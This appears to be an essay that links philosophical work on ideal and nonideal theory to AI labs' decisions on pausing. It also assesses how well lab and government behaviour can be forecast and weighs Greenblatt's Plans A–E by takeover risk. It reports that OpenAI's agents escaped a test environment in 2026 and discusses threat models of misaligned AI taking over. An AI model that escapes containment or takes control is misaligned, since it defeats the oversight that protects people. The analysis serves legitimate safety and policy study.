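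Cohen also compared the argument to a kidnapper's. Parents may have an excellent reason to pay a ransom, but the kidnapper cannot appeal to that reason to show that the payment is fair. *justice for we but not for me* (2009), a blog post on Cohen's later work, suggests that a great many people fail his standard. By that standard, someone with $10 waiting for a bus next to someone with $1 could not sincerely endorse the principle that inequality must benefit the worst off. This is a fair worry about how much Cohen demands of individuals, but it does not undermine his narrower claim that people cannot justify their conduct by citing a constraint they create themselves.

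### Ideal and nonideal theory

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished ideal from nonideal theory. Ideal theory is about which principles should govern a society, assuming full compliance (people generally obey those principles). Nonideal theory is about what to do when they don't, and covers subjects such as punishment and civil disobedience. Rawls began with ideal theory because he thought nonideal theory would lack an aim without it.

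In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argued that people can compare the options they have without knowing what perfect justice would be. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. More than 40 million people in the United States had no medical insurance, and Sen argued that an otherwise identical country where everyone was insured would be more just, though still far from perfectly just.

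Sen argued that people can't use a description of the perfect society to rank real ones by how far they fall short of it, because societies fall short in different ways. One may restrict free speech while another distributes income unfairly, and people can't tell from the description which failing is worse.

Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, defended Rawls by arguing that a small improvement today may close off a larger one later. Climbers who want to reach the highest peak can't choose a route just by comparing the heights of two lesser ones, because they may have to go down before they can go up. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises a harder version of the problem, in which a society might become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow.

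Sen's method seems sufficient when the choice has little effect on what people can do later, and Simmons is right that some choices have a large effect. But Simmons's argument depends on having a reasonable chance of reaching the ideal. If people will never comply with it, making sacrifices to move towards it may leave them worse off, much as meeting one more condition of an efficient economy can do harm in Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem.

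David Estlund defends ideals differently. In *Just and Juster* (2016), he grants that ranking the available options from less to more just is enough for choosing between them, but he denies that a standard of justice is mistaken merely because people will not meet it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he considers a man named Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the road and says he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Estlund argues that Bill's selfishness does not make the dumping permissible, and that the same would be true if the whole human race were as selfish as Bill.

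Estlund applies this to an economic system devised by Joseph Carens, in which everyone tries to earn as much as possible before tax, knowing that the government will then equalize everyone's income. Estlund supposes, for the sake of argument, that people are too selfish ever to work hard on these terms, so setting up the system would be a disaster. It could still be true that society ought to set it up *and* comply with it, just as Procrastinate ought to accept and write even if he ought not to merely accept. Estlund doesn't side with either actualists or possibilists. He needs only Jackson and Pargetter's point that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do one of them alone.

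Estlund calls "set it up and comply" a principle and "set it up" a proposal, and he says that a proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. His argument therefore helps idealistic advisers less than it may first appear to. It defends the claim that people ought to cooperate, but an adviser who tells someone to act as though others will cooperate is making a proposal, and must show that the others are likely enough to do so. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund also worries that a ban on utopian thinking would have a "chilling effect". This is a reason to keep studying ideals, but advisers can do that and still be careful about when to recommend acting on them.

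### Infeasible and improbable

Critics who call a plan unrealistic may mean that nobody could carry it out, or that nobody will. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), define a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. A feasible plan can therefore be very improbable. Estlund similarly holds that a person *can* do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. By this test, an uncaring man can help his neighbour even if he will certainly never try. Nobody has the ability to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first attempt, although it sometimes happens, because trying does not make success likely.

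Suppose two towns each have a 4.5% chance of building a flood wall. The first has the money and engineers to succeed nine times in ten if it tried, but there is only a 5% chance that its council will try. The second is certain to try but has only a 4.5% chance of succeeding. Although an insurer could treat the two towns alike, an adviser should not, because persuading the first council to try might get the wall built, whereas the second town will try anyway.

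Feasibility is also a matter of degree. A law of physics can rule a plan out, but hostile institutions or culture usually just make it harder, and these obstacles may change. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith therefore use feasibility to rank proposals as well as to reject some of them.

The difficult cases are those in which people cannot bring themselves to act. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge over a canyon but is too frightened to do it. He thinks the fear may excuse the failure without removing the requirement to cross. But the fear would be a poor excuse if the same person could manage the crossing to save a cat, or only to save people of their own race. David Wiens disputes a central step in this account, the claim that people who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it. Estlund (2015) defends the claim in *Reply to Wiens*.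 If Wiens is right, some of what Estlund counts as merely improbable is infeasible.

### Labs that cite each other's conduct

In *What Are We to Do?*, Mellor and Shea discuss a case of Estlund's in which a patient will die painlessly without an operation. Dr Slice must make the incision and Dr Patch must close it, and if only one of them does their part, the patient will die in agony. Each surgeon knows that the other is going to play golf, so each ought not to do their part. Yet it still seems true that the two of them ought to operate. Mellor and Shea conclude that what several people ought to do together can differ from what each of them ought to do alone.

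Two frontier labs might each argue that the other will carry on, so pausing alone would do more harm than good. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning about its rivals. If both forecasts are correct, each lab may take the other's conduct as given, and the best advice to either lab separately may be to continue. But the forecasts don't excuse what the labs do together, because each lab's own conduct is the other's reason for continuing. Someone advising both labs at once should therefore tell them to stop together. The labs may be very likely to refuse, but stopping is still feasible if they would succeed once both tried.

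Philosophers disagree about whether an "ought" can apply to two labs together in this way. Mellor and Shea think it can, even if the labs don't form a group with intentions of its own. They note that others, such as Anne Schwenkenbecher, accept that people can share an obligation but deny that it can differ from what each of them individually ought to do. On that view, if the labs ought to stop together, the advice to each lab cannot simply be to carry on.

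The surgeon comparison also assumes that each side is certain what the other will do and can't influence it. A surgeon who hadn't even phoned the golf course would have a weak excuse. Labs are less certain than the surgeons, and they can make offers or ask a government to intervene. A lab that says its rivals will never stop should be able to explain what it has done to find out.

It is also debatable whether carrying on is a failing. Procrastinate agrees that he ought to write the review, but a lab may sincerely believe that the danger is small, or that the world is safer with it in the race. Such a lab may be mistaken, but it is not making excuses for conduct it knows to be wrong. A lab that would stop if the others did is also not quite like Cohen's talented rich, who could each work just as hard for less money whatever anyone else did. The comparison fits best when a lab accepts that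 everyone should stop but would carry on even if its rivals agreed to stop.

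## How well the behaviour of labs and governments can be predicted

A lab is relying on a forecast if it carries on because it thinks its rivals will never stop, and so is an adviser who tells it to pause because its rivals will probably stop. People make such forecasts by reasoning about incentives, checking whether companies kept earlier promises, running role-playing exercises, consulting panels and betting markets, and writing scenarios. The second half of 2026 was a hard test of these methods because several labs and the US government changed their public positions within a few months.

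### Incentives

An analyst who forecasts from incentives works out what an actor wants, what it can do and what it would lose by each option. This usually predicts the direction of the actor's behaviour, for example that a company in a close race will resist stopping alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by lab employees, likewise says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

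This method gives no dates, and it often goes wrong when an actor has several incentives and the analyst has to guess which one the actor will follow. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that no American firm had received before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Someone thinking only about the rivalry with China would have expected the US government to protect the country's best AI companies.

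Predictions that took the government at its word might also have been wrong. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which could have cut the company off from the cloud providers it depends on. Anthropic said the designation would affect only contractors' work for the Pentagon. Traders on one market had estimated that Anthropic would be worth about $550 billion when it went public. Their estimate fell to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. They apparently expected the government to do much less than Hegseth had threatened.

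### Promises kept and broken

Analysts can count how often companies have kept their promises instead of guessing at their motives. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence, published by each company by the end of 2024, that it met each indicator.

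The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures probably understate compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some of the other companies hardly develop models, so they had less to protect. A high score doesn't prove that the promise worked, because the company might have done the same things without it.

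Forecasters can learn more from the differences between companies than from the average. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%. Someone predicting what OpenAI will do should therefore give its own record more weight than the average for a group that includes Adobe and Palantir.

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most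 of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise.

Four more companies joined later. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve companies with a published policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

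Judging by both records, most leading companies will probably do roughly what they promised, but often late and with parts missing. Neither The Midas Project's findings nor METR's count shows whether a company would pause, because publishing a policy costs little, while refusing to build a profitable model because it crosses a threshold could cost billions.

### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises let people act as governments and companies and respond to each other's moves. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising. Three of the researchers ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. They race towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam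 engine did. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

In the games, companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Governments usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually tried to cheat. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier, and those games often ended better.

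After running the games, the facilitators were more worried that a race could lead to war, because the losing side often attacked to stop the other from deploying its system. They came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic governments survive. They also concluded that changing what labs and governments stand to gain would do more than informing or lobbying them. They recommend policies that would work across a wide range of events, because the games went in so many directions.

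The 43 games are not equivalent to 43 observations of how governments and labs behave. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would outpace any government that did not act early, so the finding that governments lag behind is partly built into the game. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to defect, which may have given some players the idea. Players also face no real consequences for risking a global catastrophe at the end of a game that lasts four or five hours.

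The players also differed from the people they represented. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and most of the others were for universities, students, think tanks and training courses. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI, but that expertise does not include knowing how the Chinese leadership reasons. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The three facilitators had helped design the game and had filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators acknowledge most of these problems.

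The games are more useful for finding moves that a planner has overlooked. Teams stole model weights or research secrets so regularly that players who had spent the whole game building a lead often lost it near the end. Even without knowing how likely such a theft is, an adviser can see that a plan that relies on a lead should include ways to protect it.

Researchers have also begun to replace the players with language models. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests simulated companies, citizens and officials on 48 real decisions about AI policy from 2023 to 2025. The simulation predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly, with 95% accuracy on clear cases and 66% on hard ones. Because a language model may have memorised the real outcomes, the researchers also tried eight invented cases, and the simulation got all of them right. They recommend using the simulation to test how policies hold up under a shock,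 "not prediction". Advisers mostly need help with the hard cases, where its accuracy was only moderately better than a coin toss.

### Panels, markets and scenarios

Forecasting panels and prediction markets give probabilities before an event, so anyone can check them afterwards. Several of their questions about AI policy have resolved. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, forecasters estimated the chance that a binding federal law on AI would pass before 2026. Their estimate had fallen by about three points since May 2025, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page. Forecasters on the website Metaculus considered a US-China treaty on AI. Two questions about new federal safety rules in 2026 were still open in early December.

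| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | About 4% in May 2025, 1% at the close | No |
| US–China AI treaty (Metaculus, 11 forecasters) | 1% | No |
| New federal safety requirement for AI companies in 2026, by law or executive order (Manifold and Metaculus) | 26% in May, 21% in late July | Open |
| Federal AI safety bill enacted in 2026 (Polymarket) | 13% in late May | Open |

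The forecasters got both resolved questions right, but so would anyone who always predicts that nothing will happen. That person would also have been right about a Polymarket question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025, which resolved as No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Telling a skilled forecaster from a habitual sceptic would require some surprising outcomes.

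The open forecasting questions on US AI regulation differ in what they count. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* resolves as Yes if a law or an executive order introduces at least one new safety requirement for private AI companies. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had 820 forecasters, has the same criteria. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) describes a Polymarket question that requires a bill, which may explain why its odds were lower. An adviser who quotes any of these figures as "the chance of regulation" misstates what was forecast.

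The evidence for giving specialists' forecasts more weight is weak. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, specialists did no better overall than superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

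Experts and professional forecasters have also misjudged the speed of AI progress, which affects when politicians respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that both groups underestimated what AI would be able to do, even after earlier forecasts had turned out far too low. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and the faster pace proved closer to what happened.

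A written scenario turns assumptions about what causes what into a sequence of events, which can reveal that a plan needs two things to happen in an order nobody has considered. In *AI 2040*, for example, the United States and China coordinate before there is serious domestic regulation. Within weeks of its release, some of its authors wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that it might be better to begin with domestic regulation and expand from there. The scenario was a recommendation, so this was more a change of advice than a failed prediction, but it shows how provisional such a sequence is.

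Scenarios mislead readers who mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

### July to December 2026

The employees' letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. The letter changed what the industry said but had little immediate effect on what anyone did. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic and OpenAI issued supportive statements. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, although senior researchers at both companies had signed.

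The signatories agreed on less than the headlines suggested, even about the tools they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all 1,200 signatures as support for a pause.

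On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he wrote that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

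Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Musk also recirculated an earlier proposal for competitors to review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay and linked it to his own plan for an industry standards body.

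Some conduct changed as well. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Amodei planned to give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and that Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety concerns. OpenAI may have given up very little, because its chief financial officer had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

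OpenAI's promise on evaluators is also a rare case of one lab following another's example. It is weak evidence about whether labs would follow one another in pausing, partly because a lab gives up much less by admitting evaluators. The labs may also have already been moving in the same direction. Exame's *Trégua dos titãs* (2026) cites a report in The Information that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July to discuss a joint standards body.

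The government's position was harder to follow. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. Axios reported that this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper. In early August, the government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reported that the review's terms remained unclear. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

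On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary commitments. On 4 October he announced an AI task force. The change in tone was only partial. Bloomberg reported in November that he had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

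Congress moved more slowly. By 4 December its members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the news site Transformer, and none had become law. Amodei had also proposed compulsory rules by then.

Forecasters had anticipated only part of this. Exame reports that people who spoke to the Financial Times in mid-September thought Trump's government was unlikely to impose any brake on AI. They were right about compulsion, at least until December, but someone who relied on them might not have prepared for an accord two weeks later. The Metaculus question will resolve as No unless a law or order imposes a new requirement before the end of December. If it resolves as No, a forecaster who gave it 5% in July will receive an excellent score, even if they did not expect the accord, the task force or the auditors.

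### Which forecasts to rely on

Competition was a good predictor of what the labs would do alone. In September they offered to do unilaterally what required relatively little sacrifice, and asked for coordination or government help with the rest. An adviser could have predicted this split in June without knowing that Amodei would write an essay. The prediction would be wrong if a lab stopped training for a long time while its rivals continued.

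Companies' lapses on voluntary promises are also fairly predictable, though the evidence comes from only two sets of commitments. The December deadline is a new test. Judging by the earlier records, most of the six companies will probably appoint an auditor around the time they promised. Gaps are more likely in the parts that are most burdensome or that outsiders cannot see, such as how much the auditors may inspect and whether a bad finding delays a release. The companies may do better this time because governments are watching the accord, but an adviser should wait for evidence of improvement before relying on it.

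The timing of political shifts is much less predictable. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The commercial reasons to keep going remained, but he changed his mind because of the break-in by OpenAI's agents and because AI was speeding up its own development. To forecast his essay, someone would have had to predict the break-in, how he would interpret it and how quickly he would act.

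Responses to incidents vary for similar reasons. Anthropic's disclosure in April drew a response mainly from the government, while OpenAI's in July drew one from employees and then from executives. Trump's "hoax" remark came after both. These reactions are easier to explain now than they would have been to predict. An adviser who expects a "warning shot" to produce regulation should therefore also prepare for a voluntary review, a statement or no response.

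### A story about an actor is not a probability

The claim that labs will never slow down, because whoever stops will lose, is clear and plausible. An adviser who turns it into a number, such as a 5% chance that rivals would follow a pause, is only stating how convincing they find it. To measure the probability, the adviser would need a set of similar cases, or a record of forecasts about them, and no leading lab has yet stopped for long enough to show whether its rivals would follow.

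Explanations based on self-interest are especially hard to test because they can fit almost any behaviour. When the labs' leaders called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, questioned whether their motives were purely altruistic. He may have been right to ask, but if they had said nothing, competition would have explained their silence. If self-interest would have explained either choice equally well, it gave no reason to expect one more than the other.

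A market price can also look more reliable than it is. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows the price of a Polymarket contract falling seven points in a day to 23 cents, and lists a trading volume of $151.51. A single small trader may be able to move a price when so little is traded. The Polymarket question in the table had attracted about $99,000 in total by the end of May, which is more reassuring but still small compared with what the answer is worth to the companies concerned.

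False precision matters most when a small change in the estimate would change the advice, as it would for the lab considering an unconditional pause. If the evidence is consistent with any estimate from 10% to 60%, an adviser who writes down 10% because the story is persuasive has decided what to recommend without learning anything about the rivals.

Advisers can do somewhat better by breaking the story into smaller predictions that can soon be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away that record each forecaster's accuracy, because nobody can build a track record on a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI. The same approach would suit lab behaviour. Forecasters could estimate whether OpenAI's evaluators will have employee-like access by next summer, or whether any company will delay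 a release because of an auditor's finding. Someone who repeatedly got such questions right would deserve more trust in their predictions about a pause, but how much more is uncertain, because how well short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions is still an open problem.

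## Plans sorted by how much cooperation they need

An adviser who can't tell how much labs and governments will cooperate can write a separate plan for each level of political will. One plan might be for a world where the United States and China agree to slow down, another for one where a single careful company spends a few months on safety, and another for one where hardly anyone makes an effort. A wrong forecast then wastes some of the adviser's work but doesn't leave people without a plan. The adviser still needs forecasts to decide how much work each plan deserves.

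### One imagined world

Nearcasting is simpler because the planner works out what to do in just one world, which resembles today's. Karnofsky explained in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022) that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. A lab should probably slow down and share its safety research if the main danger is AI with the wrong goals, but slowing down could be a serious mistake if the main danger is that a hostile government builds powerful AI first. A planner can recommend very little while keeping both possibilities open, but can be specific after fixing the details of a single world.

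Later in the same series, he imagined a lab called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI that would dramatically speed up science and technology. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also invented IAIA, an organisation that tracks advanced AI projects and tries to shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty.

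Magma should spend its lead on making its systems safe and protecting them from thieves. It should also make deals with competitors, such as giving them shares in Magma so that they gain if it succeeds. IAIA should monitor projects and help careful labs share sensitive findings without passing them to careless ones. Once Magma has powerful systems it can trust, both organisations should use them to guard against dangerous systems that others may build. If that looks likely to fail, IAIA could urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, in the extreme case with cyberattacks or the threat of military force.

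The advice is detailed because Karnofsky assumed answers to the hardest questions about cooperation. He assumed that Magma and IAIA are well-meaning and competent, and that each believes this of the other, though he acknowledged that their relations might be less trusting in practice. He also assumed that Magma has at least six months to spare and is willing to use them. A lab with a three-week lead, or one whose chief executive thinks the danger is small, would need different advice.

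### Four scenarios, one of them acceptable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four scenarios. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually stop it, perhaps for decades. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the world of May 2025, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers go slowly because each threatens to sabotage the others' most dangerous projects.

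They rated each scenario on four risks. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

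Barnett and Scher consider only the first scenario acceptable, mainly because they think the technical problem is very hard. Researchers can't yet properly inspect an advanced system's goals, and learning to shape them may take decades. Of the four scenarios, only a halt is meant to provide that much time.

A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, build a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and stop its own leaders from seizing power. Under Light-Touch, companies would race each other while foreign governments stole their models. Barnett and Scher also doubt that this could last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their security. Mutual sabotage would keep development slow only if each country could see what the other was doing and strike before the other gained a decisive advantage. It would also require lab security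 that keeps out terrorists but not rival states.

The ratings are judgements about what each scenario would be like, and they make the halt look somewhat better than it should, because a low risk of war under a working global agreement is little evidence of a low risk while governments are trying to reach one. Barnett and Scher do list drawbacks, including that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They also call it an incomplete strategy, since they largely leave open how development should resume afterwards.

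Barnett and Scher thought there was too little political will for a halt in 2025, so their main request was that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building the off switch first. This is a compromise between the two kinds of advice. The goal is what everyone ought to do together, but the first step reflects a forecast that governments won't agree to the rest yet. A government that doubts the danger from misaligned AI might still take that step, because the monitoring it involves would also help deal with terrorists. They even suggest research for the scenarios they call reckless, such as how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

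A researcher deciding what to work on next year needs to know how dangerous each scenario is, how likely it is, and how much their work could change it.

### Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by the political will they require. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Despite the title, there are five plans, each with less support than the one before and usually less time for safety work.

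| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead available for safety | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort before rivals catch up |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Rapid safety work, then a handoff to AI systems |
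| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | Getting useful safety research out of AI systems and preparing for a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Increasing political will |

A handoff is the point at which people let AI systems take over nearly all the work of developing their successors, including making them safe. Under Plan A, people have years to decide whether the systems can be trusted with this work. Under Plan C, they have months, and Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky". Karnofsky's Magma, with six months to two years, would fall somewhere around Plans B and C.

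Plan D suits the kind of company described in *Ten people on the inside*. Its leaders sometimes talk about the dangers of AGI but don't take misaligned AI very seriously. A few employees do, and they have to choose precautions that the rest of the company will tolerate. Greenblatt's tiers therefore differ in their audience as well as in how much time is available. Plan A is advice to governments, while Plan D is advice to perhaps ten employees who can't commit the company to anything.

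Greenblatt estimated takeover risk at 7% in Plan A, about 45% in Plan D and 75% in Plan E. In 2026, in work connected with the *AI 2040* scenario, he raised the figure for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D unchanged. These estimates are one forecaster's opinions, and nobody can check them against past cases. They are also unsettled, since his estimate for the safest plan nearly tripled within a year.

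Each plan also contains some ideal-coordination advice. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote a roadmap for Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, though they still lean towards continuing. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do something "much less reasonable" than the roadmap recommends. They take the behaviour of rivals as given but describe what the leading company ought to do with its lead.

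Greenblatt and Larsen write that even if a company followed the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI would be "arguably the most likely outcome". That is hard to reconcile with a 45% risk in Plan D, which is supposed to be worse, unless they had become more pessimistic or meant only that takeover was more likely than any other single outcome. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, so the wording and small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

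### How to divide effort between plans

Let *p* be the probability that the world ends up with the level of political will that a plan assumes, and *r* the takeover risk if it does. Total takeover risk is then:

Σ *p* × *r*, added up over every plan

Safety research can lower this sum by reducing *r* within a plan, and persuasion or diplomacy can lower it by shifting probability from a dangerous plan to a safer one.

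Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D, which carries a 45% risk, to Plan A, which carries a 7% risk. Total risk then falls by 0.01 × (45 − 7), or 0.38 percentage points. Suppose instead that a research team lowers the risk within Plan D. Its work helps only if Plan D happens, so each point it cuts from Plan D's risk lowers total risk by *p*(D) points, where *p*(D) is the probability of Plan D. To match the campaign, the research must cut Plan D's risk by 0.38 / *p*(D) points, or by 0.26 / *p*(D) points using the later estimate of 19% risk under Plan A.

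Political will has changed a good deal since October 2025, so the table shows the result for several values of *p*(D).

| Probability of Plan D | Equivalent cut in D's risk, if A's risk is 7% | Equivalent cut in D's risk, if A's risk is 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 40% | 0.95 points | 0.65 points |
| 60% | 0.63 points | 0.43 points |

If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, a team that lowers the risk under that plan from 45% to about 44% does as much good as a campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely. Whether research or campaigning is the better choice depends on which of these is easier to achieve.

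The formula also shows why someone might neglect Plan A even though it is the safest. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 5% chance of happening. Removing all of its 7% risk would lower the total risk by only 0.35 percentage points, less than the gain from moving one percentage point of probability out of Plan D. Working out the details of an international slowdown therefore does little good if it only makes an unlikely world safer. It could do much more if a credible, detailed plan made governments more willing to agree to a slowdown.

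Moving from Plan E to Plan D can be as valuable as moving from Plan D to Plan A. Shifting one percentage point of probability from E to D lowers total risk by 0.30 percentage points, because risk is 75% under E and 45% under D. That is somewhat less than the gain from shifting a point from D to A under the original figures, but more under the later ones. It is also surely easier to get a careless company to let ten people work seriously on safety than to get two superpowers to sign a treaty.

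These sums are right only if a campaign that brings about Plan A would get its full benefit. Greenblatt's 7% applies to a world with strong international cooperation, which governments might reach because they had seen frightening evidence or were unusually competent. If lobbyists had only just pushed governments into an agreement, it might be weaker and the risk higher. Research can also help in more than one plan. For instance, a better method for detecting deception in AI systems would be useful to a ten-person team, a leading company and an international project, so its value depends on the probabilities of all three plans.

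### Whether political will can be moved

Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, and he stressed the importance of AI companies' staff and leaders. This makes sense if those plans are likely and people inside the companies can still lower the risk. *Ten people on the inside* argues similarly that if powerful AI arrives soon, at least some competitive companies will probably have very little political will, but a few well-placed people could still improve matters substantially. Planners who always assume a responsible developer with a large lead will have nothing ready for those people.

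In 2026, some advocates who lobby governments drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that political will is the main bottleneck. Going from Plan D to Plan A cuts takeover risk by 84% on Greenblatt's original estimates, or 58% on the later ones, and the two plans differ mostly in political will. Labs already know of precautions that they don't take, and many of the officials who will decide how to regulate AI have never seriously discussed losing control of it. More research won't help with either problem if nobody is willing to act on it.

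The two sides disagree mostly about how far people can move *p*. Suppose the same money could fund either research that cuts Plan D's risk by two points or a campaign to shift probability from Plan D to Plan A. If Plan D has a 40% chance, the research lowers total risk by 0.8 points. The campaign would have to shift about 2.1 points of probability to do as well, or 3.1 points if Plan A's risk is 19%. A researcher who thinks superpowers respond to their own interests and hardly ever to lobbyists will expect the campaign to fall far short, while an advocate who has watched officials change their minds may expect it to do better.

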